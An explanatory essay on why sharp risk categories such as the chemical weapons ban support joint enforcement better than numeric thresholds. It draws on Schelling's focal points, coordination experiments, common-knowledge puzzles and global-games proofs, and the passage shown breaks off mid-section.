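# Focal points, taboos and red lines: do sharp risk categories help actors coordinate?

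## Sharp categories, graded measures and the argument from coordination

The harms that governments and campaigners most want to prevent come in degrees. A war can kill a thousand civilians or a million, and an accident can be one per cent likely or ten. Yet many of the terms for such dangers are all-or-nothing, such as genocide, nuclear use and existential catastrophe (human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential). These categories discard information, since two events in the same category can differ enormously in severity. One defence of them, from game theory (the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose), is that many actors can coordinate on a sharp line, and commit themselves to it, in ways they cannot with a point along a scale. This defence bears on weapons bans, threats between states and recent proposals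 to limit artificial intelligence.

### Kinds and amounts

Suppose a government is fighting a civil war, and foreign observers want to know whether it has used chemical weapons and how many civilians it has killed. "Use of chemical weapons" is a categorical risk concept because an act either falls under it or does not. The number of civilians killed is a graded risk measure because it comes in degrees. A sarin attack crosses the category's boundary, or line, even if it kills nobody, but a month of shelling that kills ten thousand people does not.

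*Why norms are categorical* (Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues, 2018) starts from this pair because it is puzzling. The ban on chemical weapons presumably exists to reduce death and suffering, yet states penalise the use of the weapons and not the deaths. The ban can even work against its purpose. Franklin Roosevelt's military advisers argued that gas would be more effective or more humane than conventional weapons at Iwo Jima, and a rule tied to harm would have allowed its use if they were right.

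Anyone can turn a number into a category by picking a cut-off. Hoffman and colleagues imagine a rule that other states should punish any government that kills more than 1% of its civilians. Like the chemical weapons ban, this rule sorts governments into those that have broken it and those that have not. But the 1% mark is a threshold, a chosen point on a graded scale, so an observer has to estimate the share of civilians killed to tell whether a government has passed it.

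In Syria, much would have depended on which estimate was used. The UN Human Rights Office (2022) estimated that the war killed 306,887 civilians between March 2011 and March 2021. That is 1.5% of the pre-war population, according to The Irish Times' *More than 306,000 civilians killed in Syrian conflict during first decade* (2022). The same UN report referred to 143,350 individually documented deaths, or about 0.7%. The figures differ because the smaller one includes only deaths recorded with at least a full name, a date and a place, while the larger one adds a statistical estimate of the rest. A foreign ministry could cite whichever figure supported its preference for acting or staying out. Both figures also cover civilians killed in the conflict as a whole, so a rule about a government's own killings would need a further estimate.

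The 1% mark is also an arbitrary threshold, since 0.9% or 1.2% would have served as well. The Irish Times reported an average of 83 deaths a day. At that rate, one day's killing moved the share by about 0.0004 of a percentage point, so the day the total passed 1% need not have differed in any other way from the day before.

Evidence about chemical weapons can be wrong too. Inspectors test residue for the chemical and sometimes get the wrong result, but the result is either positive or negative, whereas an estimated death toll can be off by a little or a lot. Hoffman and colleagues' central result depends on this difference. They prove that states can sustain joint penalties under a categorical norm (a rule whose penalty depends on the kind of act) but rarely under a threshold norm (a rule whose penalty depends on whether a graded quantity exceeds a set amount).

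### Two states and an offender

The proof concerns a coordination game, in which each actor's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of two hunters who lose sight of each other while stalking a stag that neither can catch alone. Each can keep hunting the stag or settle for a hare. Each would prefer a share of the stag, but a hunter who keeps hunting it while her partner chases a hare gets nothing.

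Punishing a state has a similar structure when sanctions bite only if several countries impose them. Let France and the United States decide separately whether to punish a third state. Hoffman and colleagues give an example with these payoffs to each, higher numbers being better:

| | The other state punishes | The other state abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **This state punishes** | 4 | 0 |
| **This state abstains** | 2 | 4 |

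A state does worst when it punishes alone. For example, it might give up its trade with the offender while the offender trades elsewhere. If both states abstain, each keeps its 4. A state that abstains while the other punishes gets 2, which could reflect the harm of letting a partner down.

Let x be the probability France assigns to the United States punishing. France's expected payoff is 4x if it punishes and 2x + 4(1 − x), or 4 − 2x, if it abstains. Punishing is better when 4x is greater than 4 − 2x, which means x is greater than 2/3. If x is 0.5, France expects 2 from punishing and 3 from abstaining, so it abstains. If x is 0.9, it expects 3.6 from punishing and 2.2 from abstaining, so it punishes.

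The figure of 2/3 reflects the relative cost of two mistakes. Punishing alone costs a state 4 (it gets 0 where it could have had 4), and standing aside while the other punishes costs it 2. Since the first mistake is twice as expensive, a state wants better than two-to-one odds before risking it. Write *a* for the payoff from punishing together, *b* for punishing alone, *c* for abstaining while the other punishes and *d* for joint abstention. The critical probability is then

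p = (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b)).

In *The Emergence of Categorical Norms*, Yoeli, Dalkiran and colleagues call p by its usual name, risk dominance. A state that loses little by acting alone needs little assurance that others will act too. For example, if the payoff from punishing alone were 3 instead of 0, p would drop to 1/3.

This game has two stable outcomes, one where both states punish and one where both abstain. In each, neither state gains by switching on its own. Each outcome has a payoff of 4, so the payoffs give the states no reason to prefer one over the other, and the table does not include the number of people killed. A government can be certain of the crime and still do nothing. Suppose French intelligence has proof of a chemical attack, and the United States will punish if it has seen the same proof. If France thinks there is a one-half chance that the United States has seen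 it, France will abstain.

### Common knowledge

France knows the fact, but the fact is not common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) contrasts this with mutual knowledge, which requires only that everyone knows the fact. For example, every student in a class may arrive knowing that the instructor will be late, each thinking she is the only one who knows. When one of them mentions it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but they all learn that the others know.

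A puzzle in the same entry illustrates how announcing something everybody already knows can change what people do. Two diners have barbecue sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not her own, so each knows that at least one face is messy. The cook announces that at least one face is messy, and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy diners have wiped their faces. Neither moves at the first ring. Each then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen no sauce, realised that she was the messy one, and wiped her face. Because the other did not, each concludes that her own face is messy, and both wipe their faces at the second ring. Without the announcement, they could not have reasoned this way, because neither would have known that the other knew of any mess.

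A public report by weapons inspectors can do for France and the United States what the cook did for the diners. Privately telling France that the United States has the proof would not be enough. The United States also needs more than 2/3 confidence before it acts, so France would have to wonder whether the United States knew that France had the proof too. A report that each government sees the other receive answers both questions at once. The states need fairly strong expectations about each other's expectations, though not strict certainty at every level. Private evidence, however good, may not create those expectations.

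### Commitment

An actor can also make others more certain of what it will do by limiting its own later choices. In game theory, a commitment is an action that makes it impossible, or at least too damaging, for a player to do later what would otherwise suit it best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates this with a landowner who wants his neighbour's plot and threatens to build a foul-smelling sewage plant next door unless she sells. Building it would hurt him too, so she ignores the threat. He then signs a contract to supply farmers with treated sewage, with a clause that releases him only if he can double the size of his land. He will now build the plant if she refuses, so she has a reason to sell.

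The economist Thomas Schelling emphasized this paradox. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2005), which explains his share of that year's economics prize, credits him with clarifying why a party might gain by limiting its own alternatives. In the punishment game, France gains by visibly binding itself to punish. The United States then faces only the left-hand column of the table, where punishing is worth 4 to it and abstaining is worth 2, so it joins in.

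States can seldom sign contracts like the landowner's. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a pledge of reputation as a potent means of commitment and sometimes the only one. Such a pledge requires publicity, since an audience must know both what the actor promised and what it did.

### The argument in four premises

With these pieces in place, the defence of sharp categories runs as follows.

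1. The response to a danger works only if many actors take part, and each takes part only if it expects the others to.
2. Shared expectations form around sharp lines more readily than around points on a scale.
3. Actors can commit themselves to a sharp line, and breaches of it show.
4. What actors gain by coordinating on a line exceeds what they lose by having it in an imperfect place.

Therefore a categorical risk concept is worth keeping even where the underlying harm or value is continuous.

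The first premise limits the argument to dangers that no single enforcer can handle, which is the usual situation among sovereign states. The argument does not apply to enforcers that can act alone. As Hoffman and colleagues point out, for example, the US Environmental Protection Agency sues companies whose emissions push pollution above a set level. It can do so without guessing whether anyone else will.

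A focal point is an option that actors settle on because each expects the others to find it conspicuous. Premise 2 is in effect the claim that differences in kind make better focal points than amounts do. This claim is comparative, so it would not be refuted if a round number occasionally worked as a focal point.

The classic source for premise 3 is again Schelling's essay, where he says that convincing commitments usually have to be "qualitative rather than quantitative". A negotiator who swears never to accept less than $2.07½ can be asked why $2.02¼ would not do. It is easier to hold firm on a principle, such as profit-sharing, that happens to yield $2.07½. Threats need clear terms for a related reason. If the limits are vague, the threatened party can foresee that, once it has crossed them, both sides will prefer to find that no violation occurred. The threatening party may therefore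 have to attach its penalty to something visible, even if trivial, such as carrying a weapon rather than using it.

The audience must also be able to see the response. In 1950 the agency that ran the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for post-war Europe, announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to countries with poor ones. But it had not fixed the base figures, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything. Schelling reports that this scheme "suffered from implausibility".

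In the same essay, Schelling warns against defining aggression by some critical amount. He thought that when harm builds up in steps, a small penalty for each step would often be more credible than one large penalty at a chosen point. This is an argument against thresholds, but it also introduces an alternative to sharp categories, a graded response with no single line.

The fourth premise turns an explanation of categorical norms into a defence of them. Hoffman and colleagues mainly want to explain why so many norms are categorical, and one could accept their explanation and still regret that the norms are that way. They go a little further in discussing Barack Obama, whom critics faulted for considering war over Syria's chemical weapons after doing little while Bashar al-Assad killed roughly 100,000 civilians. They reply that states can sustain a norm against chemical weapons more easily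 than one against mass killing, and that the chemical weapons norm, though perhaps a poor proxy for the other, still prevents some deaths. Premise 4 makes the stronger claim that the deaths prevented, along with any other benefits of coordination, outweigh the harm that the line permits and the loss of the harmless or useful acts that it forbids.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion gives no reason to stop counting the dead. An aid agency can allocate medicine by casualty estimates while governments reserve a joint penalty for chemical attacks.

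### A useful line and a real jump

People also often defend sharp categories by claiming that acts become much worse once they cross the line, so that death by gas, for example, is far worse than death by shrapnel. None of the four premises depends on this claim. A person can accept the whole argument while thinking that a gas attack that kills a hundred people is exactly as bad as a barrage that kills a hundred. It is also possible to believe the claim and still reject the argument, perhaps because the sharp increase in badness occurs where no outside observer could detect it in time.

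Hoffman and colleagues apply the same argument to human rights. People grant these rights to every human, including a comatose patient, but not to a clever chimpanzee. The philosopher Peter Singer calls this a bias, speciesism, and he has a case if sentience or intelligence is what matters morally. The coordination account doesn't settle that moral question. It is only an account of why people can jointly enforce rights that depend on species membership but not rights that depend on a degree of intelligence. A line can also work without serving a good end. White Southerners under Jim Crow enforced segregation with a sharp definition of race, the "one drop" rule, which classified a person with any African ancestry, however little, as Black.

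A line can become more important because people rely on it. If states have kept to a ban for decades, a breach does damage beyond its immediate victims, because it weakens everyone's expectation that others will keep to the ban next time. That damage should count when judging how bad the breach was. But it comes from the reliance, and breaching a line drawn somewhere else would have done the same kind of damage if people had relied on that one instead.

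## Focal points: how actors settle on the same line without agreeing on it

People can rely on a line only if they have settled on the same one, and enemies at war can seldom meet to choose it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) argued that enemies can often settle on a line without meeting. He asked people in New Haven, Connecticut, where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if the two had not agreed on a place or time and could not get in touch. They were told that the other person had the same instructions. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and almost everyone chose noon.

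Two people trying to meet in New York without communicating have many sensible places to choose from, and each will go to Grand Central only if they expect the other to go there. A focal point resolves this because each person expects the other to find it conspicuous, and knows the other expects the same of them. Schelling wrote that "any key that is mutually recognized as the key becomes the key". Which option people recognise depends on who they are. Schelling acknowledged that his respondents might have chosen Grand Central because they lived in the New Haven area, and trains from New Haven arrive there.

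People can also settle on an option more easily if it is the only one of its type. In another problem, two parachutists with copies of the same map had to find each other. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one.

### Best, fair and agreed outcomes

A focal point need not be the best option. Two parachutists who land close together but far from the only house on the map may both walk to the house because neither knows where the other is. If they could talk by radio, they would meet somewhere between them instead.

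A focal point does not have to be fair. Schelling asked pairs of people to divide a $25 tax bill without communicating. One had an income of $100 and the other $150, and if their offers fell short of $25, each had to pay the whole bill. Most chose to pay in proportion to income, $10 and $15. He then added details about family size and spending habits, and most people switched to an equal split. The extra facts made the incomes less conspicuous, though they gave no particular reason to pay equally.

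The conspicuous choice is often also the fair one, which makes it hard to tell which quality leads people to choose it. When people in pairs each had to claim a share of $100, and got nothing if their two claims added up to more than that, 36 out of 40 claimed $50. An equal split looks fair here, but fairness doesn't explain why people also split the difference when they haggle over a ransom, since nobody thinks the kidnapper deserves half.

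A focal point also differs from an explicit agreement, since nobody proposes it, accepts it or promises to keep to it. But an announcement can create one. If a department store puts up a sign telling separated couples to meet at the information booth, they will go there even if both partners would have preferred the café.

Schelling thought focal points also influence people who can talk to each other. In most negotiations, each side would rather concede a little more than have no deal, and each knows this about the other. They therefore need some point at which each expects the other to stop conceding. A mediator's suggestion can provide that point, even if the mediator has no authority and the suggestion has no special merit.

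### "Some gas" and "no gas"

Armies face a similar problem when both want to limit a war. Schelling had people play two commanders who each wanted as much land as possible but did not want to fight. Each had to send troops to a line on a map without consulting the other. Fourteen players on each side drew their line exactly along the map's river. The 15 who avoided the river drew 14 different lines, and only one of the 56 pairings among them matched. Roads could have served as boundaries too, but the map had several, so no single road stood out.

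He concluded that tacit agreements, which the parties reach without stating them, need terms that are "qualitatively distinguishable from the alternatives". In the Second World War, for example, Germany and the Western Allies did not use poison gas against each other on the battlefield. They could in principle have settled on a partial limit, such as gas only against soldiers, only by defending forces or only after a warning. Some of these limits might have been more even-handed than a complete ban. But a complete ban needed no further detail, while under a partial limit each side would have had to guess how much gas the other thought was allowed, where and when. A wrong guess might have ended the chance of any limit.

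Schelling's examples from the Korean War were the river on the northern border, the 38th parallel, and the distinction between atomic and other weapons. He returned to the weapons distinction in his 2005 Nobel lecture. In Indochina, the United States gave the French equipment but no troops. Schelling argued that a government that sends no ground troops makes its limit plain, but one that sends some cannot easily convey how many more it will send.

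These cases illustrate the theory better than they test it. Fear of retaliation could explain why armies did not use their gas, whether or not "no gas" was a conspicuous limit. Armies from both sides crossed the 38th parallel before the front settled near it, so a focal line can fail several times before it holds. Schelling said that his analysis gave no strong new sense of how likely limited war was. He offered it as a guide to where the limits would lie if the two sides found any.

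He also proposed a more direct test, in which several people would separately write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons and win a prize if they all wrote the same one. The limit could specify sizes, targets, warnings or anything else. He predicted that people who chose simple qualitative limits would match others' answers and that the rest would match few or none, but he reported no results for this test.

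### Round numbers

Some of Schelling's own examples complicate the contrast between kinds and quantities, because they show people settling on round numbers. He asked 41 people to name an amount of money, which they could have if they all named the same one. Twelve said $1,000,000, and all but three of the 41 named a power of ten. He also observed that a car salesman who calculates his lowest price as $2,507.63 is practically asking the customer to knock off the $7.63. A flat 1% of national product won out over many different formulas proposed for contributions to UNRRA, a United Nations relief agency of the 1940s.

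Round numbers can also help a negotiator stop making concessions. A negotiator who has demanded 60% can drop to 50% and hold firm, but if she drops to 49%, the other side will expect her to keep conceding.

So a threshold can be focal. The previous section's rule that states should punish a government that kills more than 1% of its civilians would attract more support at 1% than at 1.3%. "No gas" is also a point on a scale, since it means a quantity of zero. An option can be focal if it stands out from its neighbours. Differences in kind usually stand out, and a few numbers do too.

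Numbers can be poor focal points because several may stand out at once. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, describe a 1992 experiment in which two players pooled four aces worth £10 and then claimed shares of the money without communicating. If the claims came to more than £10, both got nothing. When each player had contributed two aces, 95% claimed £5. When one had contributed three aces and the other had contributed one, they could split the money equally or in proportion to the aces. Of the players with three aces, 52% claimed £5, 12% claimed £7.50, and 24% claimed £6, a round number in between. But 48% of the players with one ace claimed £5, and a pair claiming £6 and £5 got nothing.

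A proposed limit on civilian deaths could face the same difficulty, since 1%, 5% and 10% are all round numbers. Even if every government settled on 1%, they would still have to agree on whether the deaths had passed it, which would have been hard in Syria, where the figures conflicted.

### Matching when nobody minds which option wins

Schelling called his sample unscientific. *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) and a companion paper, *Focal Points in Pure Coordination Games*, tested his idea in controlled experiments. The companion paper used games whose options differed only in their labels, so players had no reason to prefer one except that others might choose it. Like Schelling's respondents, players matched more often than they would have by chance, and other researchers have replicated the result many times.

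Mehta and her co-authors also asked how people do this. An option has primary salience if people tend to pick it when they are not trying to match anyone, perhaps because they like it or it comes to mind first. It has secondary salience if people pick it because they expect it to appeal to others. Researchers can measure the two by asking people to pick whatever they like and then paying them to guess what someone else picked. Players may also use team reasoning, which means looking for a rule, such as "choose the odd one out", that would serve everyone well if everyone followed it.

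Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, tested how well people use that rule. They offered students in San Diego $5 for choosing the same option as a partner. One set of options was James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce and Tianjin, two obscure American presidents and a Chinese city that the researchers expected to be less familiar. In this set, 64% chose Tianjin, the only city. When the options were Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and Shanghai, only 38% chose Shanghai and the rest divided almost evenly between the presidents, so players did no better than chance.

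The students could see that Shanghai was different. When the researchers paid another group to match on the option that differed from the others, 92% chose Shanghai. The students who were only trying to match seem to have looked for the most famous option instead, and found three that qualified. Similarly, with photographs of one man and three women, 57% chose the man when none of the four was a celebrity, and 35% did when all of them were.

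This is a problem for a simple version of premise 2, which says that a difference in kind is enough to make actors' expectations converge. Governments might all see that one limit differs in kind from the rest and still fail to settle on it if the other proposals are famous enough to draw attention away from it.

### Matching when players prefer different options

In all of these recent games, a match paid both players the same whichever option they matched on. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, changed this. Players chose between X and Y, and got nothing unless they matched. When a match paid $5 to each, 76% chose X, so two randomly drawn players would match with probability 0.76² + 0.24², or about 64%.

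The researchers then gave one player slightly more than $5 for matching on X, and the other slightly more for matching on Y. With a difference of ten cents, the chance of a match fell to 38%, below the 50% that two players would get by tossing coins. With payments of $5 and $6 it was 46%, and with $5 and $10 it was 47%.

The way players failed to coordinate depended on the size of the larger payoff. When it was $5.10, players whom X paid more chose X less often than players whom Y paid more did. Perhaps each expected the other to go for the extra ten cents and tried to accommodate them. When it was $6 or $10, most players on both sides chose the option that paid them more. At $6, for instance, 61% of the players whom X favoured chose it, compared with 33% of their partners.

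Schelling had expected people to put such differences aside. In his own version, one player got $3 and the other $2 if both said "heads", and the reverse if both said "tails". About 70% on each side said "heads", which implies a 58% chance of a match, slightly better than a coin toss.

Perhaps players would have tried harder for more money. In *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, Parravano and Poulsen (2015) had 288 students each choose once between A and B, for stakes of about 50p, £5 or £15. When both players were paid the same for matching, raising the stakes from £5 to £15 increased the chance of a match from 72% to 96%. When the payments were unequal, the chance stayed at about 50% at all three stakes. But the difference between the unequal payments also grew, from £1 at the £5 level to £3 at the £15 level, so players with more to lose from a mismatch also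 had more to gain from getting their way. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if only the loss from a mismatch rose.

Making an option more conspicuous does help players coordinate. Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022), in *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, showed 210 students a pie with one red slice and between one and ten white ones. Players received money only if they chose the same slice. In the games with a constant conflict of interest, the red slice paid one player more, and one white slice swapped the two players' payments. Any other white slices paid the same as the red one. As the number of white slices grew, the red slice stood out more, and more players chose it.

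The table gives the chance that two randomly drawn players would match.

| Experiment | Equal payments | Unequal payments |
|---|---|---|
| Crawford and colleagues, X or Y | 64% | 38–47% |
| Parravano and Poulsen, £5 stakes | 72% | 50% |
| Parravano and Poulsen, £15 stakes | 96% | 50% |
| Rojo Arjona and colleagues, two slices | 58% | 49–50% |
| Rojo Arjona and colleagues, eleven slices | 85% | 57–61% |

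Using eleven slices restored only part of the coordination lost to the conflict, but experience may restore more. In a second experiment, 98 students saw all four sizes of pie. Even with only two slices and payments of £10.10 and £10, 85% of them chose the red slice, compared with 54% of the students who saw only two-slice pies. Rojo Arjona and colleagues suggest that players learned to choose the red slice where it was obvious and kept doing so where it was less obvious. This fits Schelling's view that precedent matters.

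How well a focal point works also depends on the type of problem. Isoni and colleagues review experiments in which two players claimed discs on a table without communicating, and both got nothing if they claimed the same disc. When there was one disc near each player and the discs were worth 6 and 5, more than three-quarters of players claimed the nearer one. Dividing a table resembles dividing territory, so Schelling's river may be a more reliable focal point than the X and Y results suggest. But when the discs were worth 10 and 1, nearness did not significantly improve coordination.

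Another experiment in the same review separated the effect of unequal payments from that of conflicting preferences. In one game, both ways of matching favoured the same player by the same amount. Players matched more often in this game than when each preferred a different match, even with payments as unequal as 17 and 4. By analogy, a state might accept a line that benefits its rival if every other available line would benefit the rival just as much.

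### Enforcers and rivals

Premise 2 is that shared expectations form more readily around sharp lines than around points on a scale. The experiments with unequal payments did not compare the two, so they do not refute the premise, but they suggest that a conspicuous line helps most when actors care more about matching than about which line they match on.

States that have to punish an offender together may be in that position. In the example of France and the United States, neither preferred one stable outcome to the other. Real governments often will, for example when the offender is an ally of one of them, but they may still care more about not acting alone.

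Settling on the same line is harder for rivals who have to restrain themselves. Suppose two countries are developing long-range missiles and one is ahead. The leader would like both to stop at a range it has already reached and its rival has not. The rival would prefer a limit that lets it catch up, or a complete ban that makes the leader give up its advantage. A ban is more conspicuous than a limit of 1,400 kilometres, but the leader would lose the most from it.

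A sharp line can still have an advantage here. A country that rejects it has to say where else the line should go, and on a smooth scale it may have no good answer. The pie experiment gives this some support, since the red slice did better when it had many similar alternatives. Yet even with eleven slices, players with conflicting interests failed to match about four times in ten.

Rivals can also talk, which the players in most of these experiments could not. In one experiment that Isoni and colleagues describe, players reached the outcome that one of them liked best in only 19% of cases when neither could communicate, but in 96% when that player alone could send a single non-binding message. Two rival governments, however, can both make announcements, and each has a reason to announce the limit that suits it best.

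When players could see and revise each other's claims for 90 seconds, they mostly looked first for a division that wasted nothing, then for the most equal one. The discs' positions affected only who got the larger share when no equal split was available. So a conspicuous line may matter less once the parties can bargain openly over what each gets, contrary to what Schelling expected.

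## Why joint penalties can rest on a kind of act but rarely on a degree of harm

Agreeing on a line does not guarantee that anyone will act when an offender crosses it. Suppose France and the United States both accept a rule to punish any government that kills more than 1% of its civilians. When a war breaks out, each estimates the deaths and must decide whether to punish without knowing the other's estimate. Hoffman and colleagues prove that the rule will usually fail here, even if both governments make only small errors and want above all to act together.

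### What happens near the line

In the model, the true harm is equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale. Each state's estimate can be off by up to a fixed amount in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. If the payoffs are the same as in the earlier example, a state punishes only when it sees more than a 2/3 chance that the other will. The number of dead matters only because each state can use it to predict what the other will do.

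Suppose estimates can be off by at most 0.2 percentage points, and France's estimate is exactly 1%. The true figure may be slightly higher or lower, and the American estimate is as likely to be above 1% as below it. France therefore sees only a 50% chance that the United States will punish, so it abstains.

An estimate of 1.01% barely changes the odds. By Yoeli and colleagues' formula for the other state's likely estimate, France reaches 2/3 confidence only when its own estimate is about 1.07%, so it will break the rule when its estimate is between 1% and 1.07%.

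The United States can work out that France will punish only above 1.07%, so it needs an estimate of about 1.15% before it is confident enough to join in. France then needs 1.22%. Each round of reasoning adds the same amount. After fourteen rounds the threshold has passed 2%, and it keeps rising until neither state punishes anyone.

The line moves down instead if punishing alone yields 3 rather than 0, because a state then needs to be only 1/3 confident that the other will punish. A one-half chance is more than enough, so France also punishes at 0.99%, and the line keeps falling until both states punish every government, whatever it has done. The line stays in place only if the critical probability p is exactly 1/2, which would be a coincidence.

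More accurate estimates do not solve this. If the largest error were 0.02 of a percentage point, each step would be a tenth as long, but the steps would continue. The two states also cannot use different lines, because each would need its line to be higher than the other's. Nor can they agree to treat every estimate as either "above" or "below", because a government with an estimate of 1.01% still knows how close that is to the line.

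Governments may not reason through fourteen rounds, but Hoffman and colleagues do not rely on that. They also simulated populations in which higher-earning strategies spread and a few players experimented at random. The thresholds drifted until either everyone always punished or no one ever did. But these populations played for 190 rounds, and real states face far fewer mass killings than that. A threshold rule might survive for decades because borderline cases are too rare to undermine it.

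### A test with two results

Now suppose the rule is to punish any government that uses chemical weapons. Each state sends its own inspectors to test for residue. Hoffman and colleagues consider a case in which the government has used the weapons with probability 0.2 and each test is wrong 5% of the time. If the two states' errors are independent, 10,000 such cases would on average turn out like this:

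| | US test positive | US test negative |
|---|---|---|
| **French test positive** | 1,825 | 475 |
| **French test negative** | 475 | 7,225 |

France gets a positive result in 2,300 cases, and in 1,825 of them the United States does too. So when France gets a positive result, the chance that the United States has one too is 0.79. If the United States follows the rule, France expects about 3.2 from punishing and 2.4 from abstaining, so it punishes. When France gets a negative result, the chance of an American positive is about 0.06, so France abstains. The same holds for the United States, so neither gains by departing from the rule. The rule would work for any value of p between 0.06 and 0.79.

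No test result leaves France close to 50% sure of what the United States has seen, but there are always some death-toll estimates that do. Yoeli and colleagues turn this into a general condition: as a state's evidence crosses the line, its confidence that the other state will punish must rise from below p to above it. With a two-result test, confidence jumps from 0.06 to 0.79, so any p between those values meets the condition. On a smooth scale, confidence rises gradually, and in the simple model it is always 1/2 at the line, wherever the line is.

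The proof shows that states can sustain a categorical norm, but not that they will, because punishing nobody and punishing everybody are also stable.

The result also depends on how common breaches are. If only one suspected government in fifty had used chemical weapons and the tests were wrong 5% of the time, most positive results would be false. If France got a positive result, there would be only a 30% chance that the United States had one too, so France would abstain. With p at 2/3, the error rate would have to drop to just under 1% for the norm to work again. A ban that almost every state obeys therefore needs better evidence than one that states often break, unless inspectors test only where they already have strong suspicions.

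A laboratory test also produces a number, which someone then classifies as positive or negative. If traces of a nerve agent are nearly always either clear or absent, few readings fall in between, and the two-result model is a good approximation. The model is less accurate for a substance that also has civilian uses, because a faint trace could come from an attack or a leaking tank.

### Scales with a few steps

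Many scales fall between a yes-or-no test and a continuous quantity. For example, analysts might grade a government's violence from 1 to 10. Suppose the grade each state assigns can be off by up to k steps in either direction, with every error equally likely, and the rule is to punish at grade 6 or above.

Given its own grade, a state thinks the other has the same grade with probability 1/(2k + 1). The rest of the probability divides equally between higher and lower grades. A state with a grade of 6 therefore puts the chance that the other is at 6 or above at

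1/2 + 1/(4k + 2),

and a state with a grade of 5 puts it at 1/2 − 1/(4k + 2). The rule holds if p lies between these two figures. (Yoeli and colleagues' own theorem prints a range twice as wide, but their formula for the other's grade implies this one, and it matches the figures that Hoffman and colleagues give.)

If grades can be off by one step, the rule can hold when p is between 0.33 and 0.67. The range narrows to 0.40 to 0.60 at two steps and 0.48 to 0.52 at ten. At p = 2/3, the French and American rule would barely hold at one step and would fail at two. A threshold on a coarse scale can therefore work if both governments nearly always assign the same grade. As the grades become finer relative to the governments' errors, the scale gets closer to the smooth one, where the rule fails.

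### When thresholds survive

The theorem applies only when the states' errors are private. If both states saw the exact death toll, and each knew that the other saw it, they could punish at 1% or at any other figure they had settled on.

It also requires both states to be free to choose after seeing their estimates. If France had bound itself in advance to punish whenever its estimate exceeded 1%, it could not hold back at 1.01%, and the United States could rely on that commitment. But France would have to give up control of a serious decision before knowing the circumstances, and the United States would have to trust France to report its estimate honestly.

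Suppose that harm follows a bell curve instead of every level being equally likely, so that most governments do a moderate amount and extreme cases are rare. A state with an unusually low estimate will then suspect that its estimate is too low and that the other state has seen something worse. A threshold can work only at the level of harm where a state whose estimate falls exactly on it is 2/3 confident that the other state has seen something worse.

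That threshold does not depend on what the states want to prevent. If the errors are half as spread out as the harm, the threshold is about 1.4 standard deviations below the average under Yoeli and colleagues' formula, so states following the rule would punish roughly nine governments in ten. If the errors are a tenth as spread out, it is about six standard deviations below, and they would punish almost every government. Hoffman and colleagues find that populations in their simulations drift away from this threshold.

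Thresholds survive more easily when the harm itself affects what a state gains. For example, a company choosing a trading partner may prefer to avoid violent governments whatever its competitors do. It can refuse to deal with any government above 1% and has no reason to make an exception at 1.01%, because it doesn't need to guess what others will do. Governments probably care about both the deaths and acting together. Economists have studied this mix of motives since the early 1990s as "global games".

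### Global games

In a global game, each player sees a slightly inaccurate signal of the payoffs. Carlsson and van Damme's *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993) showed that this small uncertainty can leave only one reasonable outcome in a game that would otherwise have two. Morris and Shin's *Global Games* (2000) explains the result with an example in which two people decide whether to invest in a project. If both invest, each receives an amount θ. If only one invests, she receives θ − 1. Anyone who stays out receives nothing.

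If θ is above 1, investing pays whatever the other player does. If θ is below 0, it never pays. If θ is between 0 and 1, it pays only if the other player invests too, so when both know θ exactly, both might invest or neither might.

Now suppose each investor sees θ with a small error. An investor whose signal is below 0 stays out. One whose signal is slightly above 0 knows that the other may well have seen a signal below 0 and stayed out, so she stays out too. That gives someone with a slightly higher signal the same reason to stay out, and so on upward. Likewise, an investor whose signal is above 1 invests, which encourages someone just below 1 to invest, and so on downward. The two lines of reasoning meet at 1/2. An investor with that signal thinks the other is equally likely to invest or stay out, so her expected payoff from investing is θ − 1/2, which is zero.

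However small the errors are, each investor invests if their estimate is above 1/2 and stays out if it is below. Carlsson and van Damme proved more generally that, as the errors vanish, players in two-person, two-choice games choose the action that would be better if the other player were equally likely to choose either one. Morris and Shin show that the cut-off is still 1/2 with a very large number of investors, who each behave as if every possible turnout were equally likely.

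The punishment game has the same even chance at the line, but no death toll is so high that France would punish alone, and none is so low that France would refuse to join the United States. The reasoning therefore has no fixed place to start or stop, so the line drifts.

Suppose instead that punishing brings each state an extra benefit that grows with the number of dead, perhaps because voters demand action. If France's estimate is exactly at the line, it sees an even chance that the United States will punish, so it expects 2 plus the extra benefit if it punishes and 3 if it abstains. The states can therefore keep to a threshold, but only at the death toll where the extra benefit reaches 1. If that happens at 3% and they agree on 1%, both will still abstain at 1.01%, and the threshold they actually follow will rise towards 3%.

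Hoffman and colleagues also conclude that the strength of this effect, not other social considerations, sets the threshold. This version seems closer to how governments behave. It weakens the theorem, because states may be able to penalise a degree of harm, although they cannot choose which degree.

### One published figure

States are not confined to private estimates. They talk, and they read the same reports. Could they not rely on one published measurement?

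Hoffman and colleagues accept that France and the United States could enforce a threshold if they could commit to meeting at the UN and reviewing all the estimates together. They also say that Harvard students could have a norm of wearing flip-flops only when the large digital thermometer over Harvard Square shows at least 95 degrees. A student may doubt the thermometer, but she knows that everyone else sees the same number.

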